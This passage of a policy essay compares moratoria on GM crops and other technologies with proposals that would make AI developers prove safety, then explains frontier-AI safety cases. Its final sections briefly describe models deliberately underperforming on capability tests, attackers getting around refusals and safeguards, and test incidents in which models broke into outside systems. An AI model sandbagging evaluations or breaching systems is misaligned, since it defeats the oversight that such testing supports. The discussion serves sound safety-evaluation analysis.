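The model also assumes that someone will still be able to stop, learn and choose again. Europe could learn about resistant weeds from American farms because the damage was gradual and mostly stayed where the crops grew. If a technology's first serious failure could spread across borders and be irreversible, waiting would not protect a country from another's decision to go ahead.

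## 1974 to 2026: other technologies frozen until proven safe

The EU's freeze on imports ended when the Commission used a power it had held all along. Other moratoria could not be ended this way, and the conditions for lifting them differed widely. The table compares seven moratoria.

| Moratorium | Lifting condition | Who judges it | End date set in advance | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
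| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974–75 | Better knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain the organisms | The scientists themselves, then the US National Institutes of Health | None, but a conference planned for early 1975 | Scientists agreed on safety rules |
| New nuclear plants in California, since 1976 | A demonstrated and federally approved way to dispose of high-level waste | State energy commission, subject to the legislature | None | Still in force in 2025 |
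| Sulphide mining in Wisconsin, from 1998 | One similar mine that ran for ten years, and one closed for ten, without polluting water | State environment department | None | Legislature repealed it in 2017 |
| Release of GM organisms in New Zealand, 2001–2003 | None beyond the date | Parliament | October 2003 | Expired on time |
| Growing GM crops in Switzerland, since 2005 | None beyond the date | Parliament | November 2010, now the end of 2030 | In force after five extensions |
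| Bt eggplant in India, since 2010 | Independent studies of long-term safety that satisfy the public and professionals | National government | None | Still in force in 2025 |
| Fracking for shale gas in England, since 2019 | "Compelling new evidence" on predicting and managing earthquakes | Ministers | None | Lifted in September 2022, restored in October, still in force in 2025 |

These seven hand-picked cases are too few to establish a simple rule about how moratoria end, though they can disprove one. Famous moratoria tend to be the long or bitter ones, so the list probably misses many that ended quickly. Only three of the seven have ended, each in a different way.

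### Two fixed end dates

New Zealand and Switzerland both chose moratoria that would lapse unless parliament acted. In 2001, a royal commission advised New Zealand to keep its options open and proceed with caution. The Labour-led government then imposed a two-year bar on most applications to release GM organisms while it rewrote the approval law. The new law was ready in October 2003, and the government let the moratorium expire that month despite large street protests. Companies could apply again, but by 2025 nobody had grown a GM crop commercially in New Zealand.

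In November 2005, about 56% of Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on GM crops. It covers commercial planting but not field trials or the sale of GM food and feed, according to *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page from the federal expert committee on biosafety (SECB). Parliament has extended it five times.

| Decision | New end date | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | November 2013 | To wait for the results of a research programme |
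| 2013 | End of 2017 | Reluctance among farmers and consumers |
| 2017 | End of 2021 | To write rules for growing GM and other crops side by side |
| March 2022 | End of 2025 | To draft a law on some gene-edited plants |
| June 2025 | End of 2030 | That law was not ready |

Switzerland's first extension came closest to a burden-of-proof moratorium. In *GMO-free agriculture* (2009), the Federal Council said that three more years would allow time to develop the science through research it had already commissioned.

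### What the Swiss research programme found

The government requested National Research Programme 59 (NRP 59, or NFP 59 in German) in December 2005, a month after the vote. The programme had 12 million francs for 30 projects, which ran from 2007 to 2011. Its final report, *Nutzen und Risiken der Freisetzung gentechnisch veränderter Pflanzen* (2012), describes eleven projects on environmental risk.

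Nine of the eleven shared two field sites, in Zurich and at Pully, near Lausanne. Researchers grew GM wheat there and looked for effects on root fungi, wild grasses, insects, soil microbes and neighbouring plants. Swiss scientists had developed the wheat with public money and nobody planned to sell it, so no company was testing its own product. Vandals damaged the Zurich site in June 2008, and the government added 3 million francs to protect the trials. Security cost 78 centimes for every franc spent on research.

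None of the projects found an environmental risk caused by genetic engineering itself. In many characteristics, the GM wheat differed less from conventional wheat than conventional varieties differed from one another. The programme also reviewed more than 1,000 studies from other countries. These showed some harm, including resistant pests, damage to other species, lower biodiversity and weeds that spread after heavy herbicide use. The report attributed this harm to farming practices, because conventional crops can cause it too.

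That distinction answers the question of whether genetic engineering is inherently dangerous, but it is less useful to a regulator considering a herbicide-tolerant crop, because farmers buy the crop so they can spray it with the herbicide.

The programme ran no health experiments of its own because long-term studies would not have fitted into its schedule, and the organisers saw no reason why Swiss people or animals should react differently from those abroad. Their literature review found no harm from GM crops on the market. The report still recommended long-term monitoring of all new crops, similar to the reporting systems for drug side effects.

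The results showed little economic benefit. GM crops then on the market would have saved Swiss farmers money on pest control and production, but the extra cost of the seed and of keeping GM and conventional crops apart would have roughly offset the savings. Only 20–30% of consumers said they would buy GM food, although 70–80% wanted to be able to choose.

### Why parliament extended it anyway

The report with the final results came out on 28 August 2012. Six months earlier, the farmer and member of parliament Markus Ritter had proposed extending the moratorium to 2017, and 121 of his colleagues in the 200-seat lower house had backed the motion, according to TagesWoche's *Scientists' findings don't satisfy politicians*.

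Greenpeace objected that the programme had not studied health effects in depth, and that industry had often paid for the studies it reviewed. The farmers' reasons were mostly commercial. In Swissinfo's *Farmers say Switzerland isn't ready for GM plants*, Bernard Nicod of the Swiss Farmers' Association said that most customers didn't want GM food and that Swiss produce would lose its distinct reputation if farmers grew GM crops. He also doubted that researchers had looked widely enough for environmental harm.

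Nicod was wrong to say that the programme had not considered the cost of separating crops. It put the average cost at a small percentage of production costs. His commercial argument still holds, though, because the programme found little profit in the GM crops then available.

The reasons for later extensions had even less to do with safety. By the third, the government wanted time to write rules that would protect GM-free farming and consumer choice and define zones for GM crops, according to *Legal bases and requirements*, a page from the federal environment office (FOEN). Parliament extended the moratorium but rejected the rules. In 2022 it ordered a draft law on some gene-edited plants by mid-2024. The government postponed the draft to mid-2025 and then to early 2026, partly because it wanted to see what the EU would do.

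The lower house's science committee proposed extending the Swiss moratorium by two years in its report *Verlängerung des bestehenden Gentechnik-Moratoriums* (2024). The government asked for five, and the lower house agreed by 153 votes to 42, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*. The committee saw no discernible effect on the Swiss economy, which fits the modest benefits that NRP 59 had estimated. Canada and the United States had called the previous extension protectionist and incompatible with WTO rules. The Swiss government maintains that nobody can say conclusively whether it is.

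Unlike the EU during its own freeze, Switzerland set up a research programme to answer the safety question and waited for the result. But the 2005 vote had set an end date for the moratorium without a test for lifting it, so parliament could accept the findings and still extend the moratorium. A fixed end date therefore guarantees a decision, but New Zealand and Switzerland show that the decision can be either to lift the moratorium or to extend it.

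### Conditions that applicants can meet

Of the seven moratoria, only the pause on recombinant DNA ended because its condition was met. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria genes from animal viruses or new resistance to antibiotics. The pause was to last until researchers understood the hazards better or could keep the organisms from spreading.

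About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause. Under the compromise described in Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*, riskier experiments would need stronger containment, researchers would use bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, and the most dangerous experiments would remain off limits. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on these ideas.

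A laboratory could meet those requirements itself, by building a sealed room or using a weakened strain. But the scientists who wanted to resume the experiments had also written the condition for doing so and judged whether they had met it. According to the Review, some of them hoped to prevent stricter legislation by Congress. Their judgment looks good today partly because many of the feared dangers proved exaggerated, which nobody at Asilomar could have known.

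Under Wisconsin's "prove it first" law, the state could not allow a new sulphide mine until the company had pointed to similar mines in the United States or Canada, one that had operated for ten years and one that had been closed for ten years, both without polluting water. Sulphide ores often contain copper or zinc, and the waste rock can produce acid when exposed to air and water.

The test was unusually clear, but a company could only search for suitable existing mines. Creating a new example would have taken at least a decade, and a better design would not have helped if older mines had leaked. The company behind the proposed Crandon mine spent years seeking a permit, until two Native American tribes bought the site in 2003. Nobody obtained a permit for a sulphide mine while the law was in force.

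A reactor company can do even less in California, where the state energy commission must first find that there is a demonstrated, federally approved way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the national disposal site in 1987, but the Obama administration abandoned the project, and the country still had no permanent site for commercial reactor waste in 2025. Only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, but when power companies challenged California's law, the Supreme Court upheld it in 1983 because the state had defended it on economic grounds.

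England's condition for resuming fracking has a different problem, because the moratorium prevents companies from gathering some of the most useful evidence, which would come from fracking more English wells. Fracking means pumping fluid into rock at high pressure to release gas. In August 2019 it caused a magnitude 2.9 earthquake near a site in Lancashire, and ministers halted further fracking until new evidence showed how to predict and manage such earthquakes.

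### Bt eggplant in India and Bangladesh

India's condition may be the hardest to meet. A caterpillar badly damages eggplant, or brinjal, by boring into its shoots and fruit, and South Asian farmers may spray dozens of times in a season. The Indian seed company Mahyco developed an eggplant with a Bt gene that kills the caterpillar, and the national regulator cleared it in October 2009.

In February 2010, after public hearings in seven cities, the environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, halted its release until independent studies established its long-term safety "to the satisfaction of both the public and professionals". He set no deadline and did not say how public satisfaction would be measured, so a company could pay for a long feeding trial and still have no guarantee of meeting the condition.

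Bangladesh approved four eggplant varieties with the same gene in October 2013. Economists later ran a trial of one of them with about 1,200 farmers in 200 villages. Farmers in 100 villages, chosen at random, grew the Bt eggplant, while farmers in the other 100 grew a nearly identical variety without the gene. Random selection matters because the first farmers to adopt a new seed are often more skilled or better off, and might have had larger harvests anyway.

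Ahmed, Hoddinott, Abedin and Hossain published the results in the *American Journal of Agricultural Economics* in 2021. Excluding damaged fruit, yields were 51% higher in the Bt villages, and pesticide spending was more than a third lower. Farmers who already had health problems consistent with pesticide poisoning were also less likely to report symptoms if they grew the Bt variety.

This is strong evidence, but only about one season in four districts. Growers knew which variety they had, which may have affected how they farmed and what symptoms they reported. The US aid agency paid for the trial and had helped fund the crop's development. Pests may evolve resistance, which would shrink the benefit.

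The trial also did not address Ramesh's questions about long-term effects on health and on India's many native eggplant varieties. It is better evidence of the harm from waiting. If Indian farms would have had similar results, the halt has left growers there with less income and more insecticide to handle each year since 2010. In 2020 the Indian regulator allowed field trials of two other Bt eggplants, but the halt on Mahyco's crop remained.

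The moratoria in California, India and England, and in Wisconsin until its repeal, stayed in place because applicants could not meet the conditions by their own efforts. Only the scientists who paused recombinant DNA research met their condition, and they were also the only group that had written its own. It is therefore hard to tell whether their pause ended because the condition was achievable or because scientists controlled the decision.

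### A change of government

Politicians can also end a moratorium without anyone meeting its condition. Wisconsin's Republicans took full control of the state government in January 2011 but did not repeal the mining law until December 2017. A Republican governor had signed the original law, so party alone doesn't explain the repeal.

In England, the Conservatives did not keep to the condition they had set for lifting the moratorium on fracking. Liz Truss became prime minister in September 2022 and lifted it that month to increase gas supplies after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On the same day, the government published a review by the British Geological Survey, which found that forecasting earthquakes caused by fracking was still a scientific challenge. Truss's successor, Rishi Sunak, restored the moratorium about five weeks later. The Labour government elected in 2024 has promised a permanent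 ban.

In India, by contrast, the halt on Bt eggplant stayed in place after voters replaced the government in 2014. California's bar on new reactors has remained in force under governors from both parties. New Zealand's moratorium ended under the government that had imposed it. Switzerland offers no real test, because the same large parties share power there after almost every election.

A change of government is therefore neither necessary nor enough to end a moratorium. Developers also can't rely on one, because a government that lifts a freeze without new evidence gives its successor an easy reason to restore it. England's freeze on fracking was lifted for five weeks, which was far too short for anyone to start fracking again.

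### If voters want the freeze to last

Voters may see a moratorium that never lifts as a success, although the analysis above treats it as a failure. The Swiss chose theirs in a national ballot, and opponents never collected the 50,000 signatures that would have forced another vote on any extension. A citizen can accept that GM wheat is safe and still prefer a countryside without it, and research could not prove that preference wrong.

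Public opposition can help start a freeze. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, estimated that protests raised the probability of the EU's GM freeze by 30 to 50 percentage points. That figure is little more than an informed guess, since Harrison spent only a few hours on each of several hand-picked cases and had taken part in protests for restraints on AI.

Voters' support for a lasting freeze is harder to establish. The Swiss approved a five-year freeze, which parliament has since extended to 25 years. NRP 59's legal analysis concluded that a short extension to prepare new rules was permissible, but that a long-term moratorium would require a constitutional amendment, which would need another national vote. The science committee answered in 2024 that its proposed extension was constitutional because it was limited to two years and to agriculture, forestry and horticulture. That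 reasoning could justify any number of short extensions.

Californian voters' views were also unclear. In June 1976, days after the governor signed the nuclear law, they rejected a stricter measure by about two to one. They may have been content with the milder law, but they never voted on it.

Public concerns can also change while a moratorium stays the same. In ETH Zurich's *Bruno Studer, when will we see drought-tolerant CRISPR crops in Swiss fields?* (2026), Studer, a plant breeding professor who favours looser rules, writes that the debate has moved from health and environmental risks to patents, market concentration and consumer choice. *Das Gentechnikrecht im Wandel* (Isliker, Fischer and Hettich, 2026) argues that the moratorium is no longer a proportionate way to protect health or the environment, given the evidence that GM crops are no riskier than conventional ones.

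If voters simply don't want a technology, a ban would be more honest than a moratorium. Developers would know not to spend money on safety studies that could not change the outcome, and opponents would have to defend their real reasons. The NFP 59 report quotes Anne Glover, then the European Commission's chief scientific adviser, who accepted that ethical, social and economic concerns influence political decisions and asked only that politicians explain why when they set scientific evidence aside. The latest Swiss extension largely meets that request, because the committee cited the unfinished law on gene-edited plants as its reason.

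## 2023 to 2026: rules that would make AI developers prove safety

Europe had an approval law for GM crops before it had a freeze. In March 2023, AI developers faced neither an approval law nor a freeze. That month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts would use the pause to write safety protocols to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

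The letter would have held developers to the standard of proof used to convict someone of a crime. But it did not describe the evidence they would need, and the six months could have run out before anyone produced it. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no major laboratory paused.

In 2024 Akash Wasil, Joshua Clymer and four colleagues proposed a more workable rule called "affirmative safety". A regulator would set a limit for each major risk, and a developer would have to show that its work stayed below those limits. The evidence could come from the model's behaviour in tests, studies of its internal workings and training, and the company's security and emergency planning.

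If the regulator decided that a model may add no more than one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a deadly biological attack, the developer would know its target, unlike GM seed companies under the EU's 2003 regulation. But it might still have no reliable way to measure whether it had met the target.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until two conditions were met: a "broad scientific consensus" that developers would keep such AI safe and under control, and strong support from the public. More than 70,000 people have signed the statement.

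The statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met. Developers could work towards the first by publishing good research, but a determined minority of scientists could prevent a consensus for years. The second depends on public opinion, which experiments cannot settle. India's halt on Bt eggplant, still in force after fifteen years, has almost the same two conditions.

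GM crops would have met the statement's first condition but failed the second. Scientific bodies broadly agree that approved GM foods are as safe as conventional ones, yet much of the European public still doesn't want them.

Supporters can reply that people who would bear the risk should have a say in taking it. In its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute complains that companies are pursuing the technology without "broad public consent". Public support is also a check on the scientists, many of whom work for the companies or want to build the systems themselves. At Asilomar, biologists set the conditions for resuming their own experiments. Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that 64% of people in the institute's polling agreed with its position and 5% supported the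 status quo. The poll shows that people want conditions, but not what would meet them.

A ban on development also limits the evidence that could end it, as England's fracking moratorium does. Researchers could study how to control weaker systems, but not superintelligent ones. The signatories would accept that limit because they fear that the first uncontrolled superintelligence might leave no chance to correct the mistake.

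The statement reasonably lacks the detail of a law because it is a short appeal meant to unite people who disagree about much else. Anyone drafting such a law would have to say who would judge whether there was consensus and define the term. By September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders was seeking a ban on superintelligence, but Congress had no timetable for a vote, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

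### SB 1047 in California

California's legislature had already tried a narrower rule. In February 2024 Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Before training one, a developer would have had to consider whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to be able to reasonably rule out that the model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability, such as helping someone build a weapon that could kill many people.

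The bill placed the burden of proof on the developer but also let the developer judge whether it had met that burden. A company that made the determination would certify it to a new state office under penalty of perjury and then be exempt from most of the bill's other safety duties. A company that could not make it could still train the model under safeguards, including the ability to shut it down completely. Failing to prove safety therefore led to restrictions, much as it would under the milder versions of the precautionary principle that Richard Stewart distinguished.

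Lawmakers weakened the bill over the summer. They dropped the determination, the new office and the threat of perjury charges. A developer now had to take "reasonable care" to prevent its model from causing critical harm, rather than provide "reasonable assurance" that it would not. The final bill still prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence cases, where the party suing must prove that the other was careless. If the evidence about a model had been inconclusive, California's attorney general would probably have lost. The change of wording moved much of the burden of proof from the developer to the state.

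OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill anyway. It passed both houses, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of their use, and could give the public a "false sense of security". Removing the burden of proof was not enough to save the bill. Since that burden was gone, the veto is poor evidence about whether a state would accept a true burden-of-proof rule.

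### Who can block a release?

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires developers of the most capable models to publish their safety policies, follow them, and report serious incidents to the state. The largest developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives nobody the power to stop a release.

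New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. Illinois has since passed its own law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on this approach, which requires developers to disclose how they manage risk but not to convince anyone that the risk is low enough.

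The EU's AI Act goes somewhat further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations. The developer can contest that label but must supply the arguments. It must also test the model and reduce serious risks, but it needs no approval before release, whereas a GM crop is barred in the EU unless the authorities approve it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand further safeguards if its own evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", and it can restrict or withdraw a model where necessary.

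Three proposals in the US Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the federal government power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the developer must do | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Test the model and reduce serious risks | European Commission |
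| SB 53, California | In force | Publish and follow a safety framework | Nobody |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Undergo evaluation by an independent organisation, without binding federal safety standards | Federal government |
| MONITOR Act | Federal bill | Obtain approval, with independent organisations doing the testing | Federal government, by withholding approval |
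| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Meet government safety standards in tests by government evaluators | Commerce Secretary |

Only the MONITOR Act clearly makes approval a condition of release, as drug law does. If the regulator remains unsure, the model stays off the market. The SAFE AI Act sets binding standards, and its evaluators would test models before companies use them internally and again before release. But the secretary would block a model if it seemed unacceptably dangerous, and it is unclear what would happen if the tests were inconclusive. Most of the measures would not start for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem.

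The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, that draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

A law that requires approval also needs a rule for when the regulator misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a blueprint that would let a developer release its model if the government had not finished testing in time. The institute points out that such a requirement is only as strong as the testing agency's capacity. An understaffed agency could therefore let models through by default, much as deadlocked votes let GM imports into the EU.

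### Licensing without a licensing law

In June 2026, before members of Congress had made any of these three proposals, the Trump administration began to decide when some models could be released. An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The limit was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The order stated that it did not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

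Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it removed both models for everyone worldwide (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

The probable legal basis was export control law, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The department can impose a licence requirement by letter, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog adds that the letter targeted the models themselves, whereas the law's better-established uses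 concern specific controlled items.

The two sides disagreed about the evidence. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models could also find. There was no published standard for settling the argument. In practice Anthropic bore the burden of proof, because its models stayed offline until the government was satisfied.

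The order resembled an Austrian or French safeguard ban more than the EU freeze, because the government withdrew a product that customers were already using. But it ended much sooner, and Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, after 19 days.

On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI's consent was voluntary in name only, because the company had seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner (2026) also calls the practice de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare.

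The administration finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner notes that outsiders cannot tell which models it covers or who has access to it, and smaller laboratories have complained about the secrecy, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

In September six companies signed an accord with President Trump that promised internal controls and outside audits. It includes a suggestion that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, but the pledges are still voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

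During the EU freeze, officials stopped making the rulings on GM crops that European law required, while American officials began granting AI models an approval that American law did not require. In both cases, companies had to deal with a practice that nobody had written into law. The WTO complainants spent years establishing that the European freeze existed, and an AI company that wanted to challenge the American system would have trouble even identifying the rule it was supposed to have broken.

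### Objections and replies

Critics of a burden-of-proof rule point out that nobody knows what proof of safety would look like for a frontier model. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot easily show that a model lacks one, and scientists have no agreed method for predicting how a model will behave once millions of people use it. A law requiring proof of safety would therefore amount to a ban if no developer could supply it.

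Supporters can answer that the same ignorance is a poor reason to release the model, and that it may be better to wait when the risks are largest. That justifies a freeze but gives developers no way to end it. The standard has to be one an applicant could conceivably meet, such as passing named tests with named safeguards in place. The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act at least set out to define "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

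Others worry about lost innovation. Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing* warned that the June restrictions threatened to slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. The same competitive pressure affects other governments' rules. Delaying a model could also delay a medical discovery. But the harm depends heavily on the length of the delay. During a 30-day review, customers can keep using the previous model, whereas European farmers waited years for crops that most of them still cannot plant.

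The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that any regulatory choke point will become a tool of political power. The events of June 2026 support this fear. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell whether safety concerns or hostility motivated the order, because the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate Pentagon decision.

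That is a strong argument against secret and improvised licensing, but many people who raise it want a better law. The Center for American Progress would let the government restrict models temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors found to pose "unacceptable risks", with protection against political favouritism. His proposal leaves much of the burden of proof on the assessors, because a model with inconclusive results has not been found unacceptable.

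American constitutional law poses another obstacle. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that the burden of proof falls on a film censor, not the exhibitor, and that courts must be able to review a refusal promptly. Courts have not settled whether AI models or their outputs are protected speech. If they are, the government might have to justify each refusal, and Congress could not simply copy the rule for medicines.

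### How far does the GM comparison carry?

GM crops and AI differ most in their possible harms. Critics of GM crops feared allergies, resistant weeds and damage to wildlife, most of which would develop over years. Critics of AI fear mass-casualty weapons and the loss of human control, among other harms. A larger possible loss justifies a stricter standard of proof, but it also makes the standard harder to meet, because a disaster worth preventing even at a probability of one in 10,000 will almost never appear in a test.

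AI models can also spread faster than GM crops. A seed company needs growing seasons to multiply its seed, and farmers have to plant it, but anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, can copy them quickly and run them on suitable computers. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can withdraw a model, as Anthropic did in June, faster than any food company could recall a crop, but it cannot withdraw weights it has published. Regulators would therefore have good reason to demand more evidence before a company publishes weights than before it offers the same model over the internet.

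Unlike GM maize in a sealed greenhouse, which does little harm or good, an AI model can write its developer's software, help design its successor or attack outside computers before any customer has used it. A rule that applies only at release would miss these risks. The EU's 1990 directive handled the equivalent problem for GM crops with stepwise field trials. Among the federal proposals, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to this approach, with its tests before internal use.

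The small number of developers makes such supervision easier. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that with so few, the government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than private assessors. But with so few companies, every decision about a model also helps or hurts a particular competitor. Most of these companies are American, so the US government can stop a model at its source, whereas the EU could only keep other countries' crops out of its own market.

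The biggest problem with applying the GM procedure to AI is that AI models change too quickly. The average EU approval of a GM crop took almost five years. If a frontier model stays current for about six months, nearly ten generations of models would pass in that time. Developers also keep changing a model after release, by training it further or connecting it to new tools, while a GM crop's inserted genes are supposed to stay the same from one generation of plants to the next.

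A regulator could save time by reviewing a family of models and then checking only what changed in each new version. The EU's assessors do something similar when they compare a GM crop with its conventional counterpart, but last year's AI model lacks a conventional crop's record of safe use.

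## 2024 to 2026: what AI developers can show

Without decades of safe use to point to, an AI developer has to argue from tests and its knowledge of how it built the model. The usual format is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety cases developed in industries such as energy and transport after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when engineers began to doubt that following the design rules was enough to make a plant safe.

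Two papers explained how to apply safety cases to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, classified the arguments a developer could make. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, described what a safety case should contain. They placed the burden of proof on the developer, since reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe.

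### A model that can't help attack a water plant

Suppose a company wants to offer a new model to anyone with an online account. One harm it has to address is a cyberattack on a city's water supply. Following the four parts that Buhl and colleagues set out, this piece of its safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | The model as the company serves it online, with its current tools, for one year |
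| Claim | The model cannot give a person with ordinary computing skills serious help in shutting down a water plant |
| Argument | The attack requires four tasks that such a person cannot do alone, and the model cannot do any of them either |
| Evidence | Test results for each task, and a record of how the testers chose the tasks |

Clymer and colleagues call this an inability argument. The company hires a red team, people who play the attacker, to list the ways someone could use the model to shut down the plant. The red team then designs practice tasks no harder than the real ones, so a model that fails the practice tasks should also fail in a real attack. The model might, for example, try each task 50 times on a copy of a plant's control network and never succeed.

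Those failures are weak evidence that the model lacks an ability if the testers did not draw out everything it can do. The company may have trained the model to refuse such requests, and testers can mistake a refusal for an inability, but an attacker who gets around the refusal will still be able to use the ability. The testers may also have used only plain instructions, while an attacker would add better software tools. Or the model may have deliberately underperformed.

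Clymer and colleagues therefore want testers to train the model on examples of people completing the practice tasks, and to show that it still fails. The company must then argue that this training would have brought out the ability if the model had it, that later changes to the model will not add it, and that its red team finds strategies about as well as real attackers do. The last claim may be the hardest to defend.

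Even a well-prepared model with a 2% chance of completing a task on each attempt will, by chance, fail 50 times in a row about 36% of the time. An attacker who can see whether an attempt has worked can keep trying, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

Most developers accept that testing should not underestimate a model's full capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists this among the features that company policies share. But work by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, shows how hard such testing has become. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper limit on what the model could do, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one.

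METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, and the results fitted the trend from earlier models. That judgment is reasonable, but it is a much weaker basis for an inability argument than a test the model clearly fails.

Developers can no longer make the water-plant argument for some models. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's own safety policy. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

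### If the model is capable of harm

A developer in OpenAI's position can instead make a control argument, which accepts that the model could do harm but holds that safeguards would stop it. The red team then tries to get past the safeguards. The argument also depends on the safeguards being switched on. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers, a filter that screens for dangerous content, had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed. According to a blog post on the disclosure, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic then revised an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks for the worse.

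In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model would not cause a catastrophe even if it could, because it reliably behaves as the developer intends. Clymer and colleagues also describe a deference argument, in which AI advisers that have earned people's trust vouch for another system. They expected developers to move from inability arguments to control arguments and then to trustworthiness arguments as models improved, and to rely on AI advisers only once the systems became too complex for people to assess. They also warned that none of the arguments they examined was at once practical, strong and suited to very powerful systems.

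### What a clean test run is worth

Arguments about safeguards and trustworthiness rest largely on tests in which nothing went wrong, so the rule of three limits what those tests can prove, as it does for feeding trials.

By that rule, 3,000 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as one in 1,000. If people hold 100 million conversations a day with the model, it could fail up to 100,000 times a day. After 30 million clean runs, the upper limit falls to ten failures a day. A company could accept that rate for wrong recipes, but not for answers that give people working help with a weapon.

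AI developers can run millions of tests at modest cost, whereas toxicologists cannot feed 30 million rats. But the calculation holds only if somebody would notice a failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how hard failures can be to notice. The company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, and staff came across them only while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no others as serious.

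The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. There are several reasons why they may not.

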